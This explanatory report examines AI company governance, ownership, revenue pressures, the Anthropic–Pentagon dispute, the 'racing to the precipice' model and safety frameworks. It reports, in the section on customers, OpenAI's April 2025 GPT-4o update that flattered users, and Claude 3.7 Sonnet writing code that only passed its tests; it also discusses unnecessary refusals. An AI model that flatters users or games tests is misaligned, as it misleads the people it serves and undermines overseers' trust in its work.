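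Hassabis reports to Pichai, whom Alphabet's board can dismiss. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own a small minority of Alphabet's stock, but their Class B shares carry ten votes each, and together they have held just over half of the voting power, according to Alphabet's filings. They can choose the whole board if they agree, but other shareholders can decide the outcome if they don't, which cannot happen at Meta.

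### Meta under Mark Zuckerberg

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds about 61% of the votes with about 13% of the equity, according to Meta's recent proxy statements. His share of the votes is larger because he owns Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. The board can formally dismiss him, but his voting majority lets him replace the directors.

In 2025, Zuckerberg used this freedom to rebuild Meta's AI work within months. The Llama 4 models that Meta released in April disappointed developers. In June, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang. At the end of that month, Zuckerberg put Meta's AI teams into a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer. Meta split it into four groups in August and cut about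 600 of its jobs in October. Yann LeCun, the first head of Meta's research lab, announced in November that he was leaving to start a company.

Any chief executive can reorganise staff, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic do so without asking their foundation or trust. But Zuckerberg also has the final say over whether he keeps his job if the reorganisation goes badly.

Zuckerberg was also able to reverse Meta's best-known AI policy. Meta had released its Llama models with open weights, so anyone could download the trained parameters and run the models on their own computers. In July 2024, Zuckerberg published a defence of this approach, arguing that openness was safer because more people could examine the models, and that it cost Meta little because, unlike its competitors, Meta did not sell access to models. A year later, he wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety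 concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's team, without publishing its weights.

Meta had good safety reasons to move to closed models. A company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and users can strip out its safeguards. But closed models are also easier to charge for, and by then Meta was spending far more on AI than it had when Llama began. The move is therefore weak evidence of whether safety or revenue mattered more. It was also incomplete, since Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer in August 2026.

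### xAI's changes of legal form

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment overall. The Decoder noted that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of how well the company did this. The purpose was vaguer than Anthropic's or OpenAI's and did not mention AI.

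xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites a CNBC report based on state records. Musk had sued OpenAI three months earlier for abandoning its public mission. Few people noticed xAI's change until 2025.

xAI could do this easily because, unlike OpenAI, it had no charity behind it and no attorneys general to satisfy. The owners of a benefit corporation can vote to turn it into an ordinary company. Anthropic's status has the same weakness in principle, because its founders have most of the votes. But the board must also approve such a change, so Anthropic's protection comes from the trust's directors more than from being a PBC.

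Musk then merged xAI with his other businesses. xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives these as the effective dates and describes both deals as "between entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. SpaceX priced its record initial public offering on 11 June 2026, and trading was due to start the next day, according to Texas Public Radio's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026).

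Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the offering, mostly through Class B shares with ten votes each. The offering raised $75 billion for the company by selling the public about 556 million shares with one vote each. Those shares added less than 1% to a total of about 66 billion votes, so Musk gave up almost no control.

About 1.3 billion of Musk's Class B shares are performance awards that he can vote before he has earned them. They carry roughly a fifth of all votes. To earn the larger award in full, SpaceX must reach a market value of $7.5 trillion and establish a colony of at least one million people on Mars. The smaller award requires a market value of up to $6.565 trillion and data centres beyond Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year. SpaceX lists no safety condition for either award, and the smaller one rewards Musk for building AI infrastructure.

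The unearned shares also help explain why published figures for Musk's control differ. Fortune (2026) reported on a letter in which a group of investors objected that he would have 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. Leaving out the unearned shares and his unexercised options gives almost the same result, about 80% of the votes and 42% of the equity.

SpaceX's charter lets Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he holds 93.6% of that class. He can therefore be fired only if he votes against himself, as investors pointed out in their letter. Unlike Anthropic's founders, he gives up control as he sells stock, because his Class B shares generally lose their extra votes when sold.

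### Buying a team without buying the company

The Scale deal is one of several in which a large company hired a smaller company's leaders without a merger. The large company pays for a minority stake or a licence to the smaller company's technology, and hires the people it wants. The smaller company passes much of the money on to its investors and remaining staff. It continues to exist with its own board, but has often lost the people who made it valuable.

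| Deal | What the buyer paid for | Who moved |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million, mostly for a licence | Mustafa Suleyman and most of about 70 staff |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion, including a non-exclusive licence | The two founders and about 30 of 130 staff |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake | Alexandr Wang and a small group of colleagues |

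A merger normally needs a vote of the smaller company's stockholders, and the companies must notify American competition authorities before a large one. Buying non-voting stock or a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't require that notice. Regulators can still investigate such deals. In September 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger, but cleared it.

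Inflection was a public benefit corporation, with a duty to balance profit against the public interest. When its staff left for Microsoft, which has no such duty, Inflection was still bound by it but had few researchers left. Similarly, Anthropic must notify its trustees before it transfers a sufficiently capable model, but its researchers can resign without permission. Four months before the Inflection deal, OpenAI's staff could have moved to Microsoft in the same way, because Microsoft had offered them jobs and held a licence to OpenAI's technology.

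These purchases don't always make AI less safe. A start-up running out of money may cut corners, and a large company can give the same people better security and more time to test. But any safeguard attached to a company's shares or charter depends on the company keeping its staff.

### Chinese developers

Ownership of AI companies in China varies about as much. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a day apart in January 2026, months before SpaceX and Anthropic went public. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University, and its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds. MiniMax, whose founder came from the AI company SenseTime, listed with super-voting stock. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he also started, and company records have shown him controlling about 84% of DeepSeek. Alibaba develops its Qwen models in-house, much as Google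 does with Gemini.

None of them has announced anything like Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation. The strongest outside check is the Chinese state, which can demand changes to a public chatbot even if it owns no shares in the developer. Its priorities include political censorship, so state control is a poor substitute for a body whose only job is safety.

### Who could stop the person in charge

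The clearest difference between these companies and the two younger ones is what happens if the person at the top becomes reckless.

| Lab | Who can remove the chief executive | Body with a safety role | Other income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Pichai can remove Hassabis; Alphabet's board can remove Pichai | Review councils run by management | Advertising, cloud, subscriptions |
| Meta | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Review by management | Advertising |
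| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk | No safety committee in the June 2026 filing | Starlink, launches, renting out compute |
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the Foundation can replace | Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release | Very little |
| Anthropic | The board, with four of seven directors elected by the trust | The trust, which chooses directors but cannot halt a release | Very little |

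Of the five chief executives, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is the easiest to remove, but this does little for safety because Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could dismiss him for being too slow as easily as for being careless. OpenAI has the strongest formal arrangement because its committee can stop a model without removing anyone. SpaceX's June filing lists only an audit committee and a compensation and nominating committee, although its board may create others.

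That may soon change. On 29 September 2026, Pichai, Zuckerberg and Musk signed a White House accord, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. It calls for an independent board committee to oversee safety controls and receive reports from internal teams and outside auditors, according to Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence*. On 3 December the White House said the companies would aim to have these committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

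The accord is voluntary, and "independent" is a weaker standard than it sounds. Stock exchanges generally treat directors as independent if they have no job or significant business with the company, even if they owe their seats to Musk or Zuckerberg. Meta already has a stronger model for privacy oversight. In 2019, as part of a $5 billion privacy settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission made the company create an independent privacy committee whose members only a supermajority could remove, which reduced Zuckerberg's control over it. The accord has no comparable rule for safety.

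### Whether a rich parent can afford to wait

Alphabet made a net profit of about $132 billion in 2025, and Meta made about $60 billion. If holding back a model for three months cost $4 billion, Alphabet would lose 3% of a year's profit. For Anthropic, $4 billion is almost 25% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Google and Meta also don't need to sell stock to pay next year's bills, so they have fewer investors to reassure during a delay. On this view, a lab owned by a rich company should find it easier to be careful.

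Google's history supports this up to a point. By 2021 it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but chose not to release it to the public, partly because it worried about false and offensive answers. Its advertising business kept growing, and the delay did it little harm that year. But two of the engineers behind LaMDA, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, were frustrated by the caution and left to found Character.AI. Google paid billions to bring them back in 2024.

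When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it looked like a threat to Search. Google's managers declared a "code red" and announced a rival chatbot, Bard, within about ten weeks. After an advertisement for Bard was found to contain a factual error, Alphabet lost around $100 billion of market value in a day. Google was still one of the most profitable companies in the world, but its managers no longer felt able to wait. Its other income had protected it from the effects of delay only while nobody was using AI to compete for that income. By falling behind, Google could lose part of its advertising business as well as sales of its models, whereas an AI-only company would lose just the model sales.

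Rich parent companies also spend so much on equipment that leaving it idle is expensive. Alphabet's capital spending was about $91 billion in 2025 and Meta's about $72 billion, much of it for AI. Delaying a model would make this spending harder to justify to shareholders, though it wouldn't leave all of the equipment idle, because both companies can use data centres for other work, such as ranking advertisements.

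SpaceX is less able to subsidise a lab. Its AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, while Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put the whole company's net loss at $4.9 billion. The two figures use different measures of loss, but they suggest that the rest of the business, mainly its Starlink satellite internet service, covered part of xAI's losses. Starlink's profits alone could not cover a long delay at xAI, but SpaceX can rent out chips that xAI isn't using, as it already does to Anthropic, so a pause might bring in revenue.

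A company with other income can therefore afford to delay a model, but someone with the power to delay it still has to want to. Meta postponed a Muse model in 2026 over safety and security concerns, and could easily afford to. If Zuckerberg had wanted to release it anyway, no shareholder vote could have stopped him.

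## How customers and revenue shape what is built

Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic depend mostly on what people pay for the models, so their customers have more influence over how those models behave.

An AI company's incentives depend partly on how its customers pay. A company that charges a flat monthly fee benefits from keeping people subscribed, but it doesn't earn more when they use the product more. A subscriber who pays $20 and uses $15 of computing is less profitable than one who uses $5. Advertising gives the company a reason to encourage more conversations, because each one is another chance to show an ad. Businesses often pay by the amount of text a model processes, and they can compare its work and price with a competitor's. Governments may also want to use a model in ways that the company's ordinary terms forbid.

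A documented change to training or policy is better evidence of commercial influence than a plausible motive, since one can be imagined for almost anything a company does. OpenAI provided an example of such a change in 2025.

### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Users soon posted conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas and applauded someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published two posts explaining what had gone wrong.

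Companies train chatbots partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. If a user says he has quit his job to start a risky business, an answer that praises the plan will probably earn more thumbs-up than one that questions it. After enough ratings like these, the model flatters people more often. OpenAI concluded that the new score had weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

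The tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a new version of its model did not measure sycophancy, or flattery. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let some users try new models early. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's personality or honesty, even if its metrics were good.

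OpenAI has admitted both the training change and the decision to overrule its testers, but the commercial motive is partly inferred. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the trial had been more likely to come back each day, which suggests that OpenAI counted return visits in the update's favour. But ChatGPT had no advertising then, and the update's developers may simply have thought that a model was better if users liked it.

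The pressure to hold users' attention continued. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* cited a report by The Information that engagement measures were taking precedence in the late stage of training that shapes how a model talks to users. The New York Times reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that a safer new model was not connecting with users and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The Decoder saw the effects in ChatGPT's tendency to follow an answer with several suggestions for what to do next. This is weak evidence, since the suggestions may help people as well as keep them typing.

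### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman used to dislike the idea of advertising. In 2024 he said he liked paying for ChatGPT because it meant "I'm not the product", and in June 2025 he said that letting payment affect ChatGPT's answers would be a "trust-destroying moment". Mediafax's *ChatGPT în Criză* reports that in December 2025 he postponed work on advertising so that staff could improve ChatGPT, which was losing ground to Google's Gemini.

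After a short delay, OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 for adults on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not sell conversations to advertisers. It also said it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as mental health and would not optimise ChatGPT for time spent.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether ads affect OpenAI's answers. Ads could affect them even if nobody at the company sold an answer to an advertiser. If OpenAI trained models partly on revenue, it could repeat the mistake it made with the thumbs-up button. Answers that led people to click on an ad would score higher, and the model would gradually produce more of them. OpenAI has promised not to let ads influence answers, and there is no public sign that it trains models this way. But it now has more of the data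 it would need to do so. In late 2026 it gave advertisers information on click-through rates for the first time, according to AdExchanger's *The Outcomes Era’s Competing Incentives; Newsletter Growth Takes A Nosedive*.

### Brockman's memo on revenue

In April 2026, Semafor's *Why OpenAI’s slowdown isn’t as bad as it looks* argued that gaining users mattered more to OpenAI than sales did. But on 3 December, Greg Brockman told staff in a memo obtained by Bloomberg that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's most important measure, according to Constantin's *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (2026). He called weekly users only a "proxy" because OpenAI still has to turn them into revenue. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million pay, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026).

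Time-discounted revenue includes money OpenAI expects in the future, but counts it for less the later it arrives. At a hypothetical discount rate of 30% a year, $100 million expected in two years would count as about $59 million today. Long-term work can therefore still count. But Brockman also told staff to plan most projects around periods of about six months, because "two years is an eternity in AI". He made exceptions for a few long-term investments, such as using AI to develop drugs.

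Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* repeats Brockman's examples from CNBC. He said that if the same spending would attract more users in one region but more revenue in another, OpenAI should generally choose the revenue. The company would keep the free version of ChatGPT but sometimes build a new capability first for people and companies who can pay. He argued that their money helps make the capability cheaper for everyone later.

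Safety research rarely brings in revenue within six months, so a manager who followed these instructions closely might give it less computing power. Brockman tried to prevent this by telling staff to "thread safety and security through everything we do" and to resist pressures that get in the way of the mission. The memo is good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders want, but it is too recent to show what the staff will do.

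A revenue target could also do some good. The flattering update came from chasing the approval of users, many of whom paid nothing. OpenAI's Sora video app, which critics compared to TikTok, was another attempt to win attention. By April 2026 OpenAI had abandoned video generation. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company lacked the computing power even for its two priorities, a personal assistant and AI that solves hard problems. In March Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, had said she wanted to turn its 900 million users into "high-compute users" by making ChatGPT a productivity tool, according to Financial Express' *‘ChatGPT must be a productivity tool,’ OpenAI CEO tells staff*. People who use ChatGPT for work need accurate answers and have little use for flattery.

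### What business customers pay for

Anthropic already earns most of its money from businesses. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft make up nearly half of its revenue, so the five customers' share cannot include all of those sales. On average, each of the five paid about $550 million a quarter, which is more than half of Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter. If one left, Anthropic would save the cost of serving it and could sell the computing capacity to someone else, but a customer that large can still expect the company to listen to its requests.

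Much of the demand comes from programmers. According to VentureBeat, two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's revenue run rate in mid-2025, when the total was between $4 billion and $5 billion. Anthropic has since become less dependent on its two largest customers, but no less dependent on coding. By February 2026 its own coding product, Claude Code, had a run rate of more than $2.5 billion, nearly a fifth of the company's total.

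Some of what programmers want also makes models safer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that handled only the tests it had to pass. Such code is useless to a customer, and writing it is a small example of a model pursuing the wrong goal. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it advertised that they were 65% less likely than 3.7 Sonnet to take such shortcuts on tasks prone to them. Anthropic had both commercial and safety reasons to fix the problem, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

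Deciding what a model should refuse is difficult. A business that builds a product on a model can lose money when the model turns down a harmless request. In 2024 Anthropic advertised its Claude 3 models partly by saying that they made fewer unnecessary refusals. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to allow them. This was probably the right decision, because disease experts have good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens. But customers who complain about refusals hardly ever say that there are too few.

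The conflict is sharper in cybersecurity, because a model that can find flaws in a bank's software so that the bank can fix them can also find them for a thief. OpenAI told Bloomberg in December 2026 that cybersecurity was one of its new commercial opportunities. A month earlier, the headline of The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* had predicted a "showdown over AI safety" as a result.

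Price competition can also affect safeguards, because they add to the cost of each answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut prices on some models, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. In January 2025, Anthropic tested a filter that blocked most attempts to get dangerous weapons information out of Claude but added about 24% to the cost of running the model. A company in a price war might be tempted to leave out such a filter. Anthropic instead developed a later version that added about 1%. Pressure on prices can therefore lead a company to drop safeguards or, if it has already decided to keep them, to make them cheaper.

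Business customers can also hurt a company's revenue quickly when a model disappoints them. OpenAI's annualized revenue barely grew in October and November 2026, partly because its GPT-6.2 model had a slow start. Such weak growth gives a company a strong reason to hurry its next release.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over how the military could use Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical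 means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used Claude.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also thought existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, the government can lawfully buy a lot of data about people's movements and purchases. Few officials have time to read it all, but an AI system could combine it into a profile of almost everyone.

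In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

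Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for cases where an adversary might sabotage a military system.

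Anthropic's competitors made the Pentagon's threat more credible. OpenAI had won an agreement worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and Google and xAI won agreements of the same size in July. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work before the deadline. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It accepted all lawful purposes but said the contract and its technical controls still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Amodei told his staff these protections were "safety theater". After public criticism, Altman conceded the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added clearer language on surveillance.

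Anthropic can therefore refuse to supply a model for a particular use, but it cannot prevent that use if a competitor is willing to supply one. Its refusal still made the terms public and may have pushed OpenAI to strengthen its own.

### Two lawsuits with different results

Reports differ on whether the dispute ended in August 2026 because there are two cases. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court.

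| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The government-wide ban, the contractor boycott and a designation under one procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | A designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: for Anthropic | 8 April: for the government |
| Main ruling | 27 August: largely for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government |
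| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a deployed model, and that the government had continued to seek its help. The day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's chief negotiator told Amodei they were "very close" to a contract. Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was expected to appeal.

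The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April, with the United States in an active military conflict, it refused to suspend the other designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In September it ruled that Hegseth had acted within his authority, with one judge dissenting. That case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from procurements covered by the second law, but it cannot enforce the much wider ban.

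The best argument for the government is that elected leaders should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. A supplier that keeps a say over those decisions could disrupt an operation under way. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. The Pentagon says Anthropic once proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits, which would work poorly in a war.

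But this is an argument for buying from someone else. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and its lawyer told the appeals judges that the government could choose not to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The contractor boycott went much further, because a company that makes boots for the army would have had to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

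### What refusing revenue cost

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The threatened punishment was far larger. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Its revenue grew so fast that any losses are hard to see in the totals, though it might have grown faster without the dispute. The California court had also blocked the broadest part of the ban within a month.

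Refusing also brought some benefits. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart within days, and Anthropic's position probably helped it with staff who joined because they worried about AI. In April 2026 the company briefed officials on its new Mythos model, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it. A company with a weaker model would have had less protection, because the government could have replaced it without losing much.

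An earlier refusal may have cost Anthropic more relative to its size. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies with majority owners in China, wherever the companies operate. Amodei later said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That figure is Anthropic's own; a loss of $300 million would equal about 6.5% of its 2025 revenue. The decision also denied Anthropic's technology to possible competitors, so it was not purely a sacrifice for safety.

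In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising, though it left itself room to reconsider. It gave up much less potential revenue than OpenAI would have by making the same promise, because most of its revenue comes from businesses and it has far fewer free users. Advertising might also have annoyed its paying customers.

Anthropic made all three refusals while demand for its models was growing very quickly, so it could sell the capacity to other customers instead. If demand slows and some of the chips it has ordered stand idle, refusing a large customer will cost Anthropic almost the full value of the contract.

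## Competition and the companies' written safety commitments

Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI models on looser terms, because competitors were willing to supply them. AI companies similarly argue that if one of them pauses to make its models safer, the others will carry on. A simple mathematical model from 2013 helps explain when that fear leads companies to cut back on safety, and what might change their minds.

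### The racing model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, which would be equally bad for every team.

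A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose company A has a capability of 1, company B has 0.7, both know this, and their enmity is 0.5. If A takes every precaution, its score is 0. B can then win by setting its safety just below 0.7, which is worth about 0.7 to B on average, while letting A win safely is worth only 0.5. B therefore cuts its precautions, and A has to cut its own to stay ahead.

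The cuts stop when A's safety reaches 0.6. To overtake A, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, and winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.3 to it. Letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so B gives up. A wins the race with a 40% chance of disaster. Both companies are worse off than if B had never challenged, since A expects 0.6 instead of 1 and B expects 0.3 instead of 0.5.

In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1. The last two rows of this table add liability and customer demand, which are not in the original model.

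| Change to the example | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None (lead of 0.3, enmity of 0.5) | 0.60 | 40% |
| The lead shrinks to 0.1 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Enmity falls to 0.3 | 1.00 | 0% |
| A company that causes a disaster also pays a penalty of 0.25 | 0.83 | 17% |
| Customers' demand for safety makes up a fifth of the ground that precautions lose | 0.75 | 25% |

Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose each company's capability can be anything from 0 to 1, and enmity is still 0.5. If two companies know neither their own capability nor each other's, both take every precaution. If they know both capabilities, the average chance of disaster is about 42%, because a company that knows a rival is close behind has reason to cut safety to stay ahead. More competitors usually increase the danger too. With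 five companies, the chance of disaster is 60% even if none of them knows any capabilities. AI companies today publish test scores with each new model, so they know a good deal about who is ahead.

### What the model assumes

The model has one race and one winner. Real AI companies release models every few months, and OpenAI and Anthropic both earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so either can lose one round and stay in business. This reduces the danger, as lower enmity does in the model. But the assumption of a single race becomes more realistic if the first company to automate AI research gains a lead that nobody can close. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

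Safety is also a pure cost in the model, but in practice customers will pay for some of it. Programmers, for example, will pay for code that works. Customers are less likely to pay for safeguards against risks to other people. A bank gains little from a filter that keeps its AI model from explaining how to make a pathogen, and may not know whether the filter is there.

The assumption about who bears the harm matters most for liability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a disaster affects all firms equally. A reckless company therefore imposes most of the damage on others. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race in which developers that skip safety work move faster but bear the risk themselves. Liability law pushes companies towards this second situation by making the company that causes harm pay for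 it.

Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that companies might race even if a disaster would destroy them too, however large the catastrophe. For example, a company that is sure its rival will go ahead is exposed to the rival's disaster whatever it does, so holding back protects it very little.

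Reputation has similar limits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Boeing did so even though it had plenty to lose from a crash, in court and in the market.

### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that competition can also improve safety. If one company adopts a good safeguard and still does well, customers, staff and governments press its competitors to copy it. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", and it was one of the reasons the company published a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, in September 2023.

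Competitors did copy the idea. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) counts this as a success and adds that some other companies now use filters similar to Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks by law.

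In the same post, Anthropic acknowledges what did not work. It had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous capability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the evidence turned out to be ambiguous, and the US government moved towards promoting AI instead of restricting it. Anthropic also concedes that its safeguards so far came at a "reasonable" cost, while later ones might be impossible for one company to achieve. So the race to the top has worked for measures that were a small burden compared with falling behind, which are the measures companies would have the least reason to cut in the racing model.

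### How a safety framework works

Safety frameworks consist of rules that require a company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold. The company has to test the model to find out whether it has reached the threshold.

A model reaches one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards for such a model include filters that block dangerous answers, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

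The hardest part is telling whether a model has reached the threshold. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them doesn't prove that a model can help a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long trial with real laboratory work, but its results were also ambiguous. Companies also have more powerful models by the time such studies finish. In cases like this Anthropic has added the safeguards as a precaution. A company in a greater hurry could decide from the same evidence that its model was below the threshold.

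### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The second version, in October 2024, kept that promise but loosened some of the rules around it. For example, it extended the interval between required rounds of tests from three months to six. Anthropic had completed one round three days late, and it said the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

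A change in May 2025 looks worse. Anthropic's policy required strong protection against theft of the weights once a model reached the third safety level, and the company amended it to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who knows its systems well. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the third-level rules. Anthropic said that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This may be correct, but relaxing a rule just before having to comply with it gives outsiders little reason to rely on the company's future rules.

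In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful company stopped while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models.

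Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its risks are contained. Anthropic will then delay until it is at least as safe as those competitors. Neither promise applies if even one competitor is close behind and cannot make that case.

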